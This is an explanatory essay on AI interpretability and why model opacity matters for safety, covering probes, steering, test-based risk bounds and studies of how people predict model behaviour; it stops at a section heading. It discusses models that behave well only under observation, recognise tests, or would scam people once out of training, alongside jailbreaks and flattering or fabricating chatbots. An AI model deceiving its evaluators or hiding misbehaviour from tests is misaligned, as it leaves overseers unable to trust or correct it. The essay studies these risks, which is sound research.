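# Why it matters for safety that people cannot interpret AI systems, and what has been tried to understand them

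## What it means not to understand a system one has built

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain, in human terms, what happens inside an AI system. It is needed because engineers train the most capable systems, including the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, on examples instead of writing the rules they follow. These systems are neural networks, which are very large arrangements of simple arithmetic units. Their makers can run them, copy them and print every number in them, but may still be unable to say why a system gave one answer and not another. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concluded that researchers could not yet explain in human-understandable terms how general-purpose AI arrives at its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, still describes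 the inner workings of models as poorly understood.

### How a network comes to do what it does

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the total through a simple function. One common function leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a neuron has the weights 0.5 and −0.3. For the inputs 2 and 1, the total is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the neuron's output, called its activation, is 0.7. For the inputs 1 and 3, the total is −0.4, so the activation is 0. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with the input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. A large model has billions of weights.

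Training sets those weights. They start as random numbers. A computer feeds the network an example, compares the output with the desired one and calculates the loss, a number that grows with the error. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and does this again over an enormous number of examples. For a language model the examples come mostly from ordinary text, and the desired output is the next word. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the rule as

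θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)),

where θ stands for all the weights together, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to each of them, and η for the size of the step.

A network with one weight shows how training works. Suppose the network multiplies its input by w, and its only training example says that the input 2 should yield 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error with respect to w is −16, so with a step size of 0.05 the weight moves to 1.8, the output to 3.6 and the squared error to 5.76. After more steps, w settles at 3. Nobody typed in the 3, but anyone can see from it that the network has learned to multiply by three. Training works the same way with billions of weights, but people can't read what the network has learned from them.

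Ordinary software is different because somebody wrote each behaviour into it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a delivery app, which lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. If the tip button breaks, a programmer can look for the faulty line of code, but a trained network has no such line to find. Its developers chose the architecture, the data and the training rule, and its behaviour emerged from training. As Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". In an image network, for instance, the early layers may come to detect edges and the later ones faces, though no one coded either.

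This is why people often say that these systems are grown more than built, a remark Amodei credits to his co-founder Chris Olah. A gardener chooses the species, light, water and trellis, which roughly determine where the plant will grow but not its exact shape. The comparison also describes how researchers work. Emmanuel Ameisen, who studies Anthropic's models, said in a podcast interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly that his team studies them much as one would study a mouse. They watch which parts become active in which situations, switch a part off, and check whether the behaviour stops.

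Amodei is probably overstating when he calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Simon and colleagues and the newsletter Hyperdimensional both point to the steam engine, which worked for a long time before thermodynamics explained it. The parallel is imperfect, though, because the builder of an engine had chosen every valve and knew what it was for, while nobody chose any particular weight in a neural network.

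### What the builders can see

Researchers can observe a neural network more fully than biologists can observe an organism. Simon and colleagues stress that nothing about the learning process is hidden, since researchers can record every weight, activation, gradient and value of the loss. Thomas Fel, who works on vision models, objects to the phrase "black box" for this reason. In Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, he calls the network a glass box because all the numbers are visible, even though their meaning is unknown.

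People lack a description that connects the numbers inside an AI system with its behaviour. A researcher can show that an answer followed from a sequence of multiplications and additions, and run the sequence again. But for most answers she cannot say which operations mattered, what the intermediate results stood for, or, without testing it, how a slightly different question would have changed the answer.

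In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) illustrate the difference between having information and being able to use it. They print a photograph of a lion twice, once as the raw code of the image file and once as a picture. The code contains more information, but only the picture would let a person on the savannah recognise the lion in time. Similarly, a network's makers have its numbers, but that does not mean they can use them. Simon and colleagues therefore name complexity, rather than opacity, as the obstacle. They are right if opacity means that something is out of sight. More usually, though, a system is called opaque when people can observe its behaviour but cannot state the reasons for it, and a network can be opaque in that sense even when all its numbers are visible.

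Philosophers were using the term "epistemic opacity" for this lack of understanding before language models existed. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Paul Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps on which trust in the result depends. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds this definition too narrow, and San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. The graded version seems more useful for neural networks, because a partial explanation can make a system less opaque without making it transparent.

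Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, accepts that relying on a language model involves the same kind of opacity as relying on a human expert. The example of an expert also shows that "understanding" covers several abilities, which need not go together.

### Predicting, explaining and learning

A baker presses a thumb into each batch of dough to decide whether it is ready for the oven. His shop assistant has watched him for years and can predict when he will keep customers waiting, such as on a cold morning, but she has no idea what he is feeling for. A food scientist studies him and finds that he responds to how slowly the dent fills. She can state the mechanism, but she cannot tell one dent from another by touch, and she would be worse than the assistant at predicting when the bread will come out. After two years, his apprentice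 judges dough as well as he does but cannot explain how.

Predicting an AI system's behaviour means knowing what it will do, including on inputs that nobody has tried. A company deciding whether to release a model needs this kind of understanding most directly. Testing provides some of it, but as Barez and colleagues point out, a test can confirm that a model has a capability, not that it lacks one. Stating the mechanism means saying which internal steps produce a behaviour, accurately enough to predict how altering a step will change that behaviour. Such an account would give a reason to trust predictions about untested cases. Learning from the system means acquiring what it has picked up from its data. Amodei gives biology as an example of where this is missing, because networks have become better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but the patterns they find often give biologists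 no insight.

Scholars disagree about which of these abilities counts as understanding. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats successful prediction as necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) defines understanding a domain as having a mental model of its structure that helps one predict and compress its data, and explanation as passing that model on to someone else. It also cites the philosopher Henk de Regt for the contrary view that understanding a phenomenon is simply having an explanation of it. The apprentice may well understand dough on the mental-model view, but he does not on de Regt's. For safety, the label matters less than not mistaking evidence of one ability for evidence of another.

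A mechanism can also be explained at more than one level, and an explanation at one level does not replace an explanation at another. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) borrows an example from the neuroscientist David Marr, in which bird flight can be explained by aerodynamics and lift or by feathers, muscles and bones. Similarly, one researcher might establish that a network has learned to approximate addition, while another might trace which neurons carry the digit.

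### Reading and changing what happens inside

To describe a mechanism, researchers need units that mean something. Many single neurons don't respond to just one recognisable thing, though some do, so they are less suitable units than they first seemed. Hyperdimensional describes a neuron in a vision model that seemed to respond to both cats and cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

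A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. For example, if the list x holds the activations of three neurons, the direction v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) might correspond to the text being in French. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, written v·x, measures how strongly the feature is present. A French sentence that produces x = (2, 5, 1) gives 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2.0, while an English one that produces x = (0, 5, 0.5) gives 0.4. The middle neuron is the most active in both cases but carries no information about the language. In real models, these lists have thousands of entries.

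Some features match human ideas closely. Ameisen reports that the neurons that activate for "somebody is tall" also activate for the same sentence in French, so the model has one representation of tallness rather than one for each language. Other features may not match human ideas so closely. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use concepts for which people have no word, and they note that most research has studied concepts people readily recognise.

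To find a direction, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from the activations. They run the network on many French and English sentences, record x for each, label the French ones 1 and the English ones 0, and fit the weights w and the constant b in

p = sigmoid(w·x + b).

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into one between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability. With w = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and b = −1, the French sentence above scores sigmoid(1.0) = 0.73 and the English one sigmoid(−0.6) = 0.35. Training changes only the probe, not the network. Alain and Bengio, who introduced the method, compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In ResNet-50, a network that names the objects in photographs, they found that the probes' error fell from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the deepest point they measured,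 as the information that distinguishes one object from another became steadily easier to read.

A successful probe shows that a property can be read from a network's activations, but not whether the network has learned anything about that property or uses it. Alain and Bengio also attached probes to a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits. Although its weights were still random, the probes' error fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent on the way through the network.

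Steering is one way to test whether a direction plays a part in producing a model's behaviour. The researcher replaces the activations x partway through the computation with x + αv, where α sets the size of the change, and lets the network continue. With α = 3 and the French direction v, the English sentence's (0, 5, 0.5) becomes (1.8, 5, 2.9), and the probe's score rises from 0.35 to 0.92. That rise follows from the arithmetic alone, so the test is whether the model's output changes. If the model now begins to write French, the direction plays a part in producing its behaviour. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) explains that a linear probe suits steering because the direction it has learned can serve directly as v, added to push the model one way and subtracted to push it the other.

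Anthropic once amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Ameisen describes a related but more informative experiment. When asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, the model normally replied that it did not know him. When the researchers activated the neurons that signal a famous name, it answered anyway. The team found that some of the model's ordinary fabrications also occurred because these neurons activated by mistake.

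Steering is unreliable, however, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines its failures. Successful steering can also mislead researchers. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that makes a model refuse requests may not be the only way the network represents refusal.

Amodei argues that many of the risks people associate with AI result from its opacity. Whether he is right depends partly on how well people can predict a model's behaviour by testing it from outside, and which inputs make those predictions fail. It also depends on how much of the behaviour is explained by the mechanisms researchers claim to have found, and whether the behaviour changes as expected when they interfere with those mechanisms. A method that works on a small network may fail on a commercial one, or may work there but reveal only what a simpler test would have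 shown. It is also an open question how much of what a network has learned a person can learn from it, and how much of it can be described in human terms at all.

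## Arguments that opacity is dangerous, and the replies

Amodei's essay of April 2025 sets out the case as a developer sees it. It argues that developers cannot rule out a model taking harmful actions nobody intended, because they cannot tell from its internal workings what it will do. They also cannot guarantee that it will withhold dangerous knowledge. Users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer requests it normally refuses, and developers learn of each one only when someone finds it. Developers also cannot set firm limits on a model's errors, which keeps models out of financial and safety-critical work where a few mistakes could do great harm. In mortgage assessments, opacity is a legal obstacle because the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. Amodei adds that opacity makes it hard to know how large the danger is, or whether an AI system could be sentient.

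He has a commercial interest in interpretability, since he writes in the same essay that Anthropic hopes to gain an advantage from it. But he gives several separate arguments that anyone can examine, and some are much stronger than others.

### Clean tests and rare failures

Suppose a developer runs a model on n independent test prompts and sees no failure. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still give a clean run 5 per cent of the time is the p that solves

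(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher rate, more than 95 per cent of such test runs would include at least one failure. After 10,000 tests without a failure the bound is 0.0003, which still allows up to about 3,000 failures over 10 million uses.

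Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and strongly recommends that surgeons learn it, so that they don't call a technique safe just because nothing has gone wrong yet. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the same calculation for side effects that did not appear in trials.

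The true number of failures may be zero, so the bound is not a forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such bounds as cautious estimates can have the opposite effect in later calculations. They recommend starting with a probability distribution over p that reflects everything already known, then updating it with the test results. Distributions meant to express ignorance give conflicting answers. If every failure rate between 0 and 1 is considered equally likely before testing, the expected number of failures in 10 million uses is about 1,000 after 10,000 tests without a failure. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, it is about 500.

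Opacity matters because people usually predict how a machine will behave from knowing how it works. If ten lorries cross a new bridge safely, the crossings alone only show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of the next one bringing it down is below about 26 per cent. An engineer can be far more confident than that because she has calculated the strength of the steel. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for a language model, so predictions about its behaviour have to rely almost entirely on tests.

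The bound also holds only if use resembles the tests and the tests would have caught a failure. Testing a model on ten thousand polite questions in English reveals little about how it will respond to a user who spends an evening trying to trick it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises similar questions about drug trials that report no harm: how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Finally, 3,000 failures are dangerous only if a single failure can do serious damage. That is doubtful for clumsy summaries and much more plausible for instructions on making a poison.

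Developers can learn more from a small test than how many prompts passed or failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer, even when the model would usually refuse. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts will almost always pass a single test. But if users send 1,000 such prompts once each, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 per cent.

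The team then looked at how the riskiest prompt gets riskier as the number of prompts grows. Suppose, using invented figures, that the riskiest prompt in 100 succeeds once in 10^6 attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 succeeds once in 10^4. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. Jones and colleagues found that the exponent tends to keep shrinking by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. It should therefore be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000, which means the riskiest prompt in 100,000 would succeed about once in 60 attempts.

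They tested this on two Claude models and their base models, using machine-written requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the forecasts for the riskiest prompt were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the ten riskiest. For efficiency, most of the experiments measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is only a stand-in for useful instructions.

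This is a substantial reply because it required no knowledge of the models' mechanisms. But it addresses only the difference in scale between testing and use, and Jones and colleagues state that they assume the prompts in both come from the same distribution.

### Two models that pass the same tests

Tests are less informative still if a model behaves differently because it is being tested. Imagine one model that has the aims its developers intended and another that behaves well only under observation. If both would pass every test, passing gives no reason to favour either explanation. In terms of probability,

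odds after testing = odds before × P(results | second model) / P(results | first model).

Both probabilities on the right are 1, so the odds do not change, however many tests the developer runs. Amodei compares relying on outward behaviour in this case to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him. The answer may be worth something, but it is obviously unreliable.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the argument without assuming deceit in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview. He asks the listener to imagine watching early humans to find out whether they care about having descendants. One theory is that they do, and another is that they merely have desires that lead to children in their surroundings, in which case their birth rates may fall once they invent contraception. Under both theories,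 early humans would reproduce successfully, and do better as they became cleverer, so watching them do so supports neither. Soares thinks the same applies to chatbots, which would be helpful in training whether they had acquired the intended aims or others that happened to coincide with them.

The reasoning is valid, but it relies on the strong assumption that the second model passes *every* test. Suppose the model recognises each test with 99 per cent reliability and misbehaves whenever it doesn't. Its chance of passing 1,000 independent tests is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record would be strong evidence that a model is not of this kind. With 99.999 per cent reliability, it would pass all 1,000 tests about 99 per cent of the time. It could also pass without recognising any tests if it misbehaved only when given some rare opportunity that no tester had thought to offer. How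 much researchers can learn from behaviour therefore depends on how well models recognise tests, which researchers have to measure.

Soares also accepts that behaviour provides some evidence. He says people should look where the two theories predict different things, and he regards cases where chatbots go badly wrong as evidence of drives nobody wanted. The argument alone also cannot show how likely the second model was to begin with. In 2025, Amodei wrote that some people found the theoretical case for deceit or power-seeking thoroughly compelling and others found it laughable, and that he sympathised with both.

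The argument does give a reason to look inside models. If one model distinguishes tests from use and the other doesn't, some computation in the first makes the distinction, though researchers may lack the means to find it. But if developers train a model until its internal signals look harmless, they may improve only those signals. Amodei therefore recommends that developers treat interpretability like a hidden exam, using it sparingly and being very hesitant to train on it.

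### Repairs that reach only the symptom

When a model misbehaves, developers can train it on examples of better behaviour or add an instruction. Either can improve the model's behaviour without showing what has changed inside it. Suppose a model praises bad essays, and its developer trains it on a thousand essays until it criticises the bad ones. The developer cannot tell from its responses to essays whether it has lost its general tendency to please people or has learned only to criticise essays, in which case it will go on praising bad business plans.

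Soares gives some real cases in an interview. He says that when ChatGPT flattered its users too much, OpenAI could only instruct it to stop, which largely failed, and that when Elon Musk's company retrained its chatbot Grok to be less "woke", Grok began calling itself Hitler. These anecdotes mainly show repairs that failed openly, while the argument is about repairs that seem to succeed. His remarks on chatbots and psychosis are closer to the argument. He says that when chatbots are asked what to tell a user who shows signs of psychosis, they all recommend sleep over telling the person that he is the chosen one, but they do something different in actual conversations. A developer who checked the repair by asking that question would have approved a model that still had the fault.

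A test on business plans would have revealed that the essay critic was only half repaired, so the developer doesn't strictly need to know the mechanism, though knowing it would help in choosing which test to run. Researchers can establish by argument that a repair may leave the cause in place, but to learn how often it does, they need experiments in which they know the cause beforehand.

Medicine looks like a counterexample to the claim that opacity is dangerous, because doctors treat patients with some drugs whose workings nobody understands. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration doesn't require a known mechanism if a drug is safe and has some efficacy. Its example is metformin, a diabetes drug that entered clinical trials in the 1980s and whose mechanism is still unclear.

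However, such drugs are rarer than people often claim. Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, started from reports that 7 per cent of approved drugs have no known primary target and that up to 18 per cent lack a well-defined mechanism. They compared the chemical structures of these drugs with those of substances known to act on more than 2,500 targets, and then searched the literature. Most of the targets had already been published, and only 13 FDA-approved drugs remained without one. Knowing a drug's target doesn't fully explain how it works, and the recorded target can also be wrong. Specialists accepted that benzquinamide, an anti-nausea drug, worked through histamine and muscarinic receptors, but when Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues tested it, they found no substantial effect on either. People had used the drug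 with a false account of how it worked. This supports the medical comparison, but it is also a reason for anyone who publishes explanations of neural networks to be cautious.

A more serious problem with the comparison is what the tests can show. A molecule cannot behave differently because it is in a trial, as a language model might. A drug trial can also recruit patients much like those who will take the drug, for the condition it is meant to treat, whereas people use language models for almost anything. Even with these advantages, pharmacologists look for the mechanisms by which drugs work. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action* mentions that knowing a drug's mechanism can help to identify side effects and may allow a shorter second phase of trials. *Complementary Dual Approach for In Silico Target Identification of Potential Pharmaceutical Compounds* adds that this knowledge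 is crucial for developing combination therapies for cystic fibrosis. The example of medicine supports using an opaque product when the trials resemble its use and doctors keep watching for harm afterwards, but gives much less support when neither is true.

### Opaque people and unfamiliar minds

People are opaque too, and everyone relies on them. Firms hire bookkeepers even though employers cannot distinguish an honest one from a patient embezzler by interviewing them. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) give the example of a driver who would often struggle to explain why they chose one parking space over the one beside it. They argue that because people cannot spell out their own reasoning, and advanced models are now similarly complex, it is ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of a model's reasoning.

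Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would reply that we trust people because they are similar to us, and AI systems are not. When a colleague says she would return a lost wallet, her listener can guess how she would act when alone, because he knows what usually leads him and his friends to say such things. A language model may produce the same sentence because its training on text and on users' ratings favoured it. If the process behind its answers is unlike human thinking, it could act quite differently from a person in a situation that neither its training nor its tests covered, and an observer who reasoned from human cases would fail to predict this.

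Soares illustrates the danger with the human appetite for sugar and fat, which led people to eat healthily when such foods were scarce but now leads them to eat junk food. He believes models acquire "shallow, superficial drives for proxies of the training targets" in a similar way. A chatbot that learns from users' approval may learn to flatter them instead of helping them, and it will look the same as a helpful chatbot as long as the training examples include nobody whom flattery would harm.

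It follows that a model may work in an alien way, but the evolutionary analogy can't establish that today's models do. Developers can inspect their models and test them in situations they invent, and evolution had no equivalent. Language models also learn from what people have written, so some of the ways they reach their outputs may be familiar. Ameisen reports a single representation of tallness across languages, which looks like an ordinary human concept. But a model could use ordinary concepts in strange ways, so researchers have to examine how it gets from input to output.

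Shared biology is only part of why people can rely on one another. Firms also audit their bookkeepers, require a second signature on large payments, and can take an embezzler to court. They can apply some of this to AI systems by limiting what a system may access and recording what it does. But the threat of prison deters a bookkeeper because she has something to lose, and nobody knows what would deter a model. Every copy of a model also has the same flaws, whereas bookkeepers differ from one another. The comparison with people therefore shows that relying on an opaque system is sometimes reasonable, but it doesn't justify trusting a model as much as a person with the same record.

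### Whether knowing the parts would predict the whole

The arguments so far would be a weaker case for interpretability if explaining a model's parts didn't help to predict its behaviour. In his 2022 essay *The limited upside of interpretability*, Peter S. Park argues roughly that it doesn't. His argument centres on computationally irreducible processes, whose future states can't be calculated without going through the intermediate steps. The Earth's orbit is reducible, since astronomers can work out where the Earth will be far in the future without following every day in between. Park quotes ecologists who think that ecosystems often aren't reducible, and he argues that a very capable AI acting in the world would resemble an ecosystem more than an orbit. The most efficient way to predict such an agent would then be to run it in the exact environment in question.

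As evidence, he cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from its neurons up, and blames its failure on irreducibility. Beren, a commenter on the essay, thinks that mismanagement and hype could explain the failure just as well. Beren also expects networks to be much easier to study than brains, partly because researchers can repeat an experiment on identical copies.

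If Park is right, opacity becomes more worrying, because developers would have only a finite number of tests to rely on. It matters more, though, whether irreducibility rules out the predictions needed for safety. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld studied irreducibility in cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours, and there are 256 such rules. For each one, they grouped cells into blocks, discarded some of the detail, and looked for a rule that the blocks obeyed. They found one for 240 of the 256.

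Under rule 146, for example, the cells form patterns that seem random. But if the cells are grouped in threes, and each block counts as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks exactly follow the much simpler rule 128, under which a run of 1s shrinks from its edges until it disappears. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, and it was the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew had been proved irreducible. They found a predictable version of it too, but only by tracking the pattern 01010, which the rule never generates. This gives only the correct but useless prediction that the pattern won't appear after the first step.

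Erik, another commenter on Park's essay, makes the same point about AI using AlphaZero, a chess program. Nobody can predict its individual moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might find a computation that checks whether a model is still in training, alter its result, and see the model start trying to scam people in a simulation. Erik calls this picture unrealistically optimistic but thinks nothing in Park's argument rules it out. Park accepts that such broad predictions are possible but thinks researchers would need extreme luck to obtain them quickly. He would rather make experiments safer, as high-security laboratories do for dangerous viruses. Erik objects that an experiment can hardly reveal a deceptive model unless the model has a chance to act on its deception, or believes it does.

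Hendrycks and Hiscott raise a related doubt. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind would have to leave out most of the unusual cases, where the risks often arise. That seems right for an explanation of everything a model does, but less clearly right for an answer to a single question. As Beren points out, the way a model represents chairs may have no bearing on whether it deceives people. Hendrycks and Hiscott still favour looking inside models, by reading and altering patterns of activity across many neurons. They disagree with Amodei about the level at which to study a network.

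Cellular automata cannot show whether "is this model deceptive?" is more like the question that rule 128 answers or the one about 01010. To find out, researchers have to make a prediction from a real network's parts and check it against what the network does.

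## Experiments on how well people predict AI behaviour

Anyone who hands a task to a chatbot is predicting what it will do, usually without knowing how it works internally. For example, a business owner who sees a model summarise a meeting well may let it answer clients' emails. Most experiments on such predictions test how well people can tell when a model will answer correctly. A few others have produced behaviour that surprised even specialists.

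### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what people conclude about a language model from a single answer. Respondents to an online survey estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The team collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, nobody revised their estimate, so the team trained BERT, a small language model, to pick out pairs for which people would.

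People revised their estimates in fairly regular ways. Given a random pair that changed people's minds and a random pair that didn't, BERT could tell which was which 81% of the time (an AUROC of 0.81), compared with 50% by chance.

Vafa and colleagues then compared these expectations with what eight models actually did. They scored each prediction as

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's confidence that it will, and α is the weight given to the model's errors. They divided the average by the highest value it could have had. A larger α represents a more cautious user, who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). That threshold is 50 per cent for α = 1 and 99 per cent for α = 99. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight at the 50 per cent threshold, 0.569. At 99 per cent it had the worst, 0.379, while the much weaker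 Alpaca had 0.392. Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can give people false confidence when errors are costly.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because a better model can score lower even when people's confidence in both models is right on average. Suppose one model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and people are 90 per cent confident about every question, while another answers 50 per cent correctly and people are 50 per cent confident. With α = 99, the better model scores 0.17 and the worse one 0.50, although a user with a 99 per cent threshold wouldn't rely on either. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca was also small, and it was calculated from 500 sampled pairs of questions and BERT's estimates of people's confidence.

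The individual cases are more convincing. After seeing Llama-2 correctly track football players as they swapped positions, some respondents became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, which it got wrong. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in AI. Its example is a word problem about picking kiwis, to which researchers at Apple added the irrelevant detail that five of the kiwis were a bit small. The models they tested did substantially worse on problems altered in this way.

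People seem slow to adjust to this unevenness. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), users carried their expectations from one task to another, as if forming a single picture of the AI.

### Choices without a correct answer

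An AI assistant that spends money or negotiates for someone often faces choices that depend on taste. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people to make economic decisions about risk, waiting, generosity and strategy. The participants then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they came close. In every problem, their average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Participants also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose as they had. Those with more experience of generative AI were no more accurate. Participants in another version of the experiment predicted other people's choices instead, and were substantially more accurate.

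He and colleagues describe a person's prediction as

ρa + (1 − ρ)m + rb,

where a is that person's own choice, m is the average human choice, and b is the difference between the AI's choice and m. A perfect predictor would have ρ = 0 and r = 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that people give £30 of £100 to charity on average and the AI gives £50. Someone who would give £20, with ρ = 0.4 and r = 0.3, would predict 8 + 18 + 6 = £32.

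He and colleagues also show that improving the AI can leave such people worse off. Suppose a user's loss from relying on the AI is the square of its error, she expects the error to be half its true size, and she would lose 10 by making the decision herself. If the AI is off by 8, she expects a loss of 4² = 16, so she decides for herself and loses 10. If its developers reduce the error to 5, she expects a loss of only 2.5² = 6.25, so she hands over the decision and loses 25.

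GPT-4o is no longer recent, and He and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may make choices closer to what people expect. They think people's habit of projecting their own preferences onto AI is more likely to last, because two people with different preferences who each expect the AI to share theirs cannot both be right about the same choice.

### What people find hard and what models find hard

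People also use difficulty to predict performance. Anyone who can do long division can presumably add two small numbers, and people naturally expect the same of a machine. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested this expectation on 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The models did additions, solved anagrams, answered questions about geography and science, and reorganised information such as timetables. The team used a survey to rate each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on the percentage of people expected to fail it. They also asked each question in 15 wordings.

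Within each kind of task, the models generally made more errors on questions people considered harder. But they were not reliable even on the easiest questions, except for GPT-4 on easy science questions. GPT-4 did better than its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. Models trained to follow instructions declined to answer less often than models without this training, and more often gave plausible but wrong answers instead. People whom Zhou and colleagues asked to check the answers often accepted wrong ones. They caught enough of the errors only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams.

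The study left out models that reason at length before answering. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later published dozens of examples of similar failures in newer systems, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call these examples anecdotal, and because the examples were hand-picked, they cannot show how common the problem is.

*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) provides better evidence on newer models. It tested them on 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. With extended reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro solved 99.4 per cent of the questions and GPT-5.1 solved 93.2 per cent, but GPT-5.1 solved only 8.8 per cent when it had to answer immediately. Someone who had seen GPT-5.1 in one setting and expected a similar score in the other would have been badly wrong.

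The human error rates explained 18 per cent of the variation between questions in the models' average accuracy with extended reasoning, while the marks the examiners had assigned to each question explained 5 per cent. Human error rates were therefore the better predictor, but still a weak one. Park and colleagues also found models with nearly the same score but almost opposite patterns of errors. One failed mainly on questions that people also get wrong, while another solved the hardest questions but missed some that people find easy.

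How much the questions that people find hard differ from those that models find hard depends on the task. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that, in one subject, more than 90 per cent of models easily solved 70.4 per cent of the questions people found hardest. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of word puzzles with spelling rules, models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92 per cent of the time, although people found them easy and the models clearly knew them.

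*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) provides the strongest recent evidence of agreement between humans and models. It used 160 puzzles about inferring the best explanation, and the correlation between human and model accuracy across them was 0.668. People were right 48.7 per cent of the time on puzzles that at least three quarters of the models failed, and 84.6 per cent of the time on puzzles that at least three quarters solved.

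*LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared children with models that process both images and text. Across six kinds of task, the tasks that were hard for children were broadly the same ones that were hard for models, but within a task, the match between which questions were hard was weak. For example, children were relatively better at addition and models at fractions. This suggests why people can feel they understand a model and still predict its mistakes badly. A parent might correctly guess that a model would do better at vocabulary than at mentally rotating shapes, but have little idea which sums it would get wrong.

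### Predicting success from what a task demands

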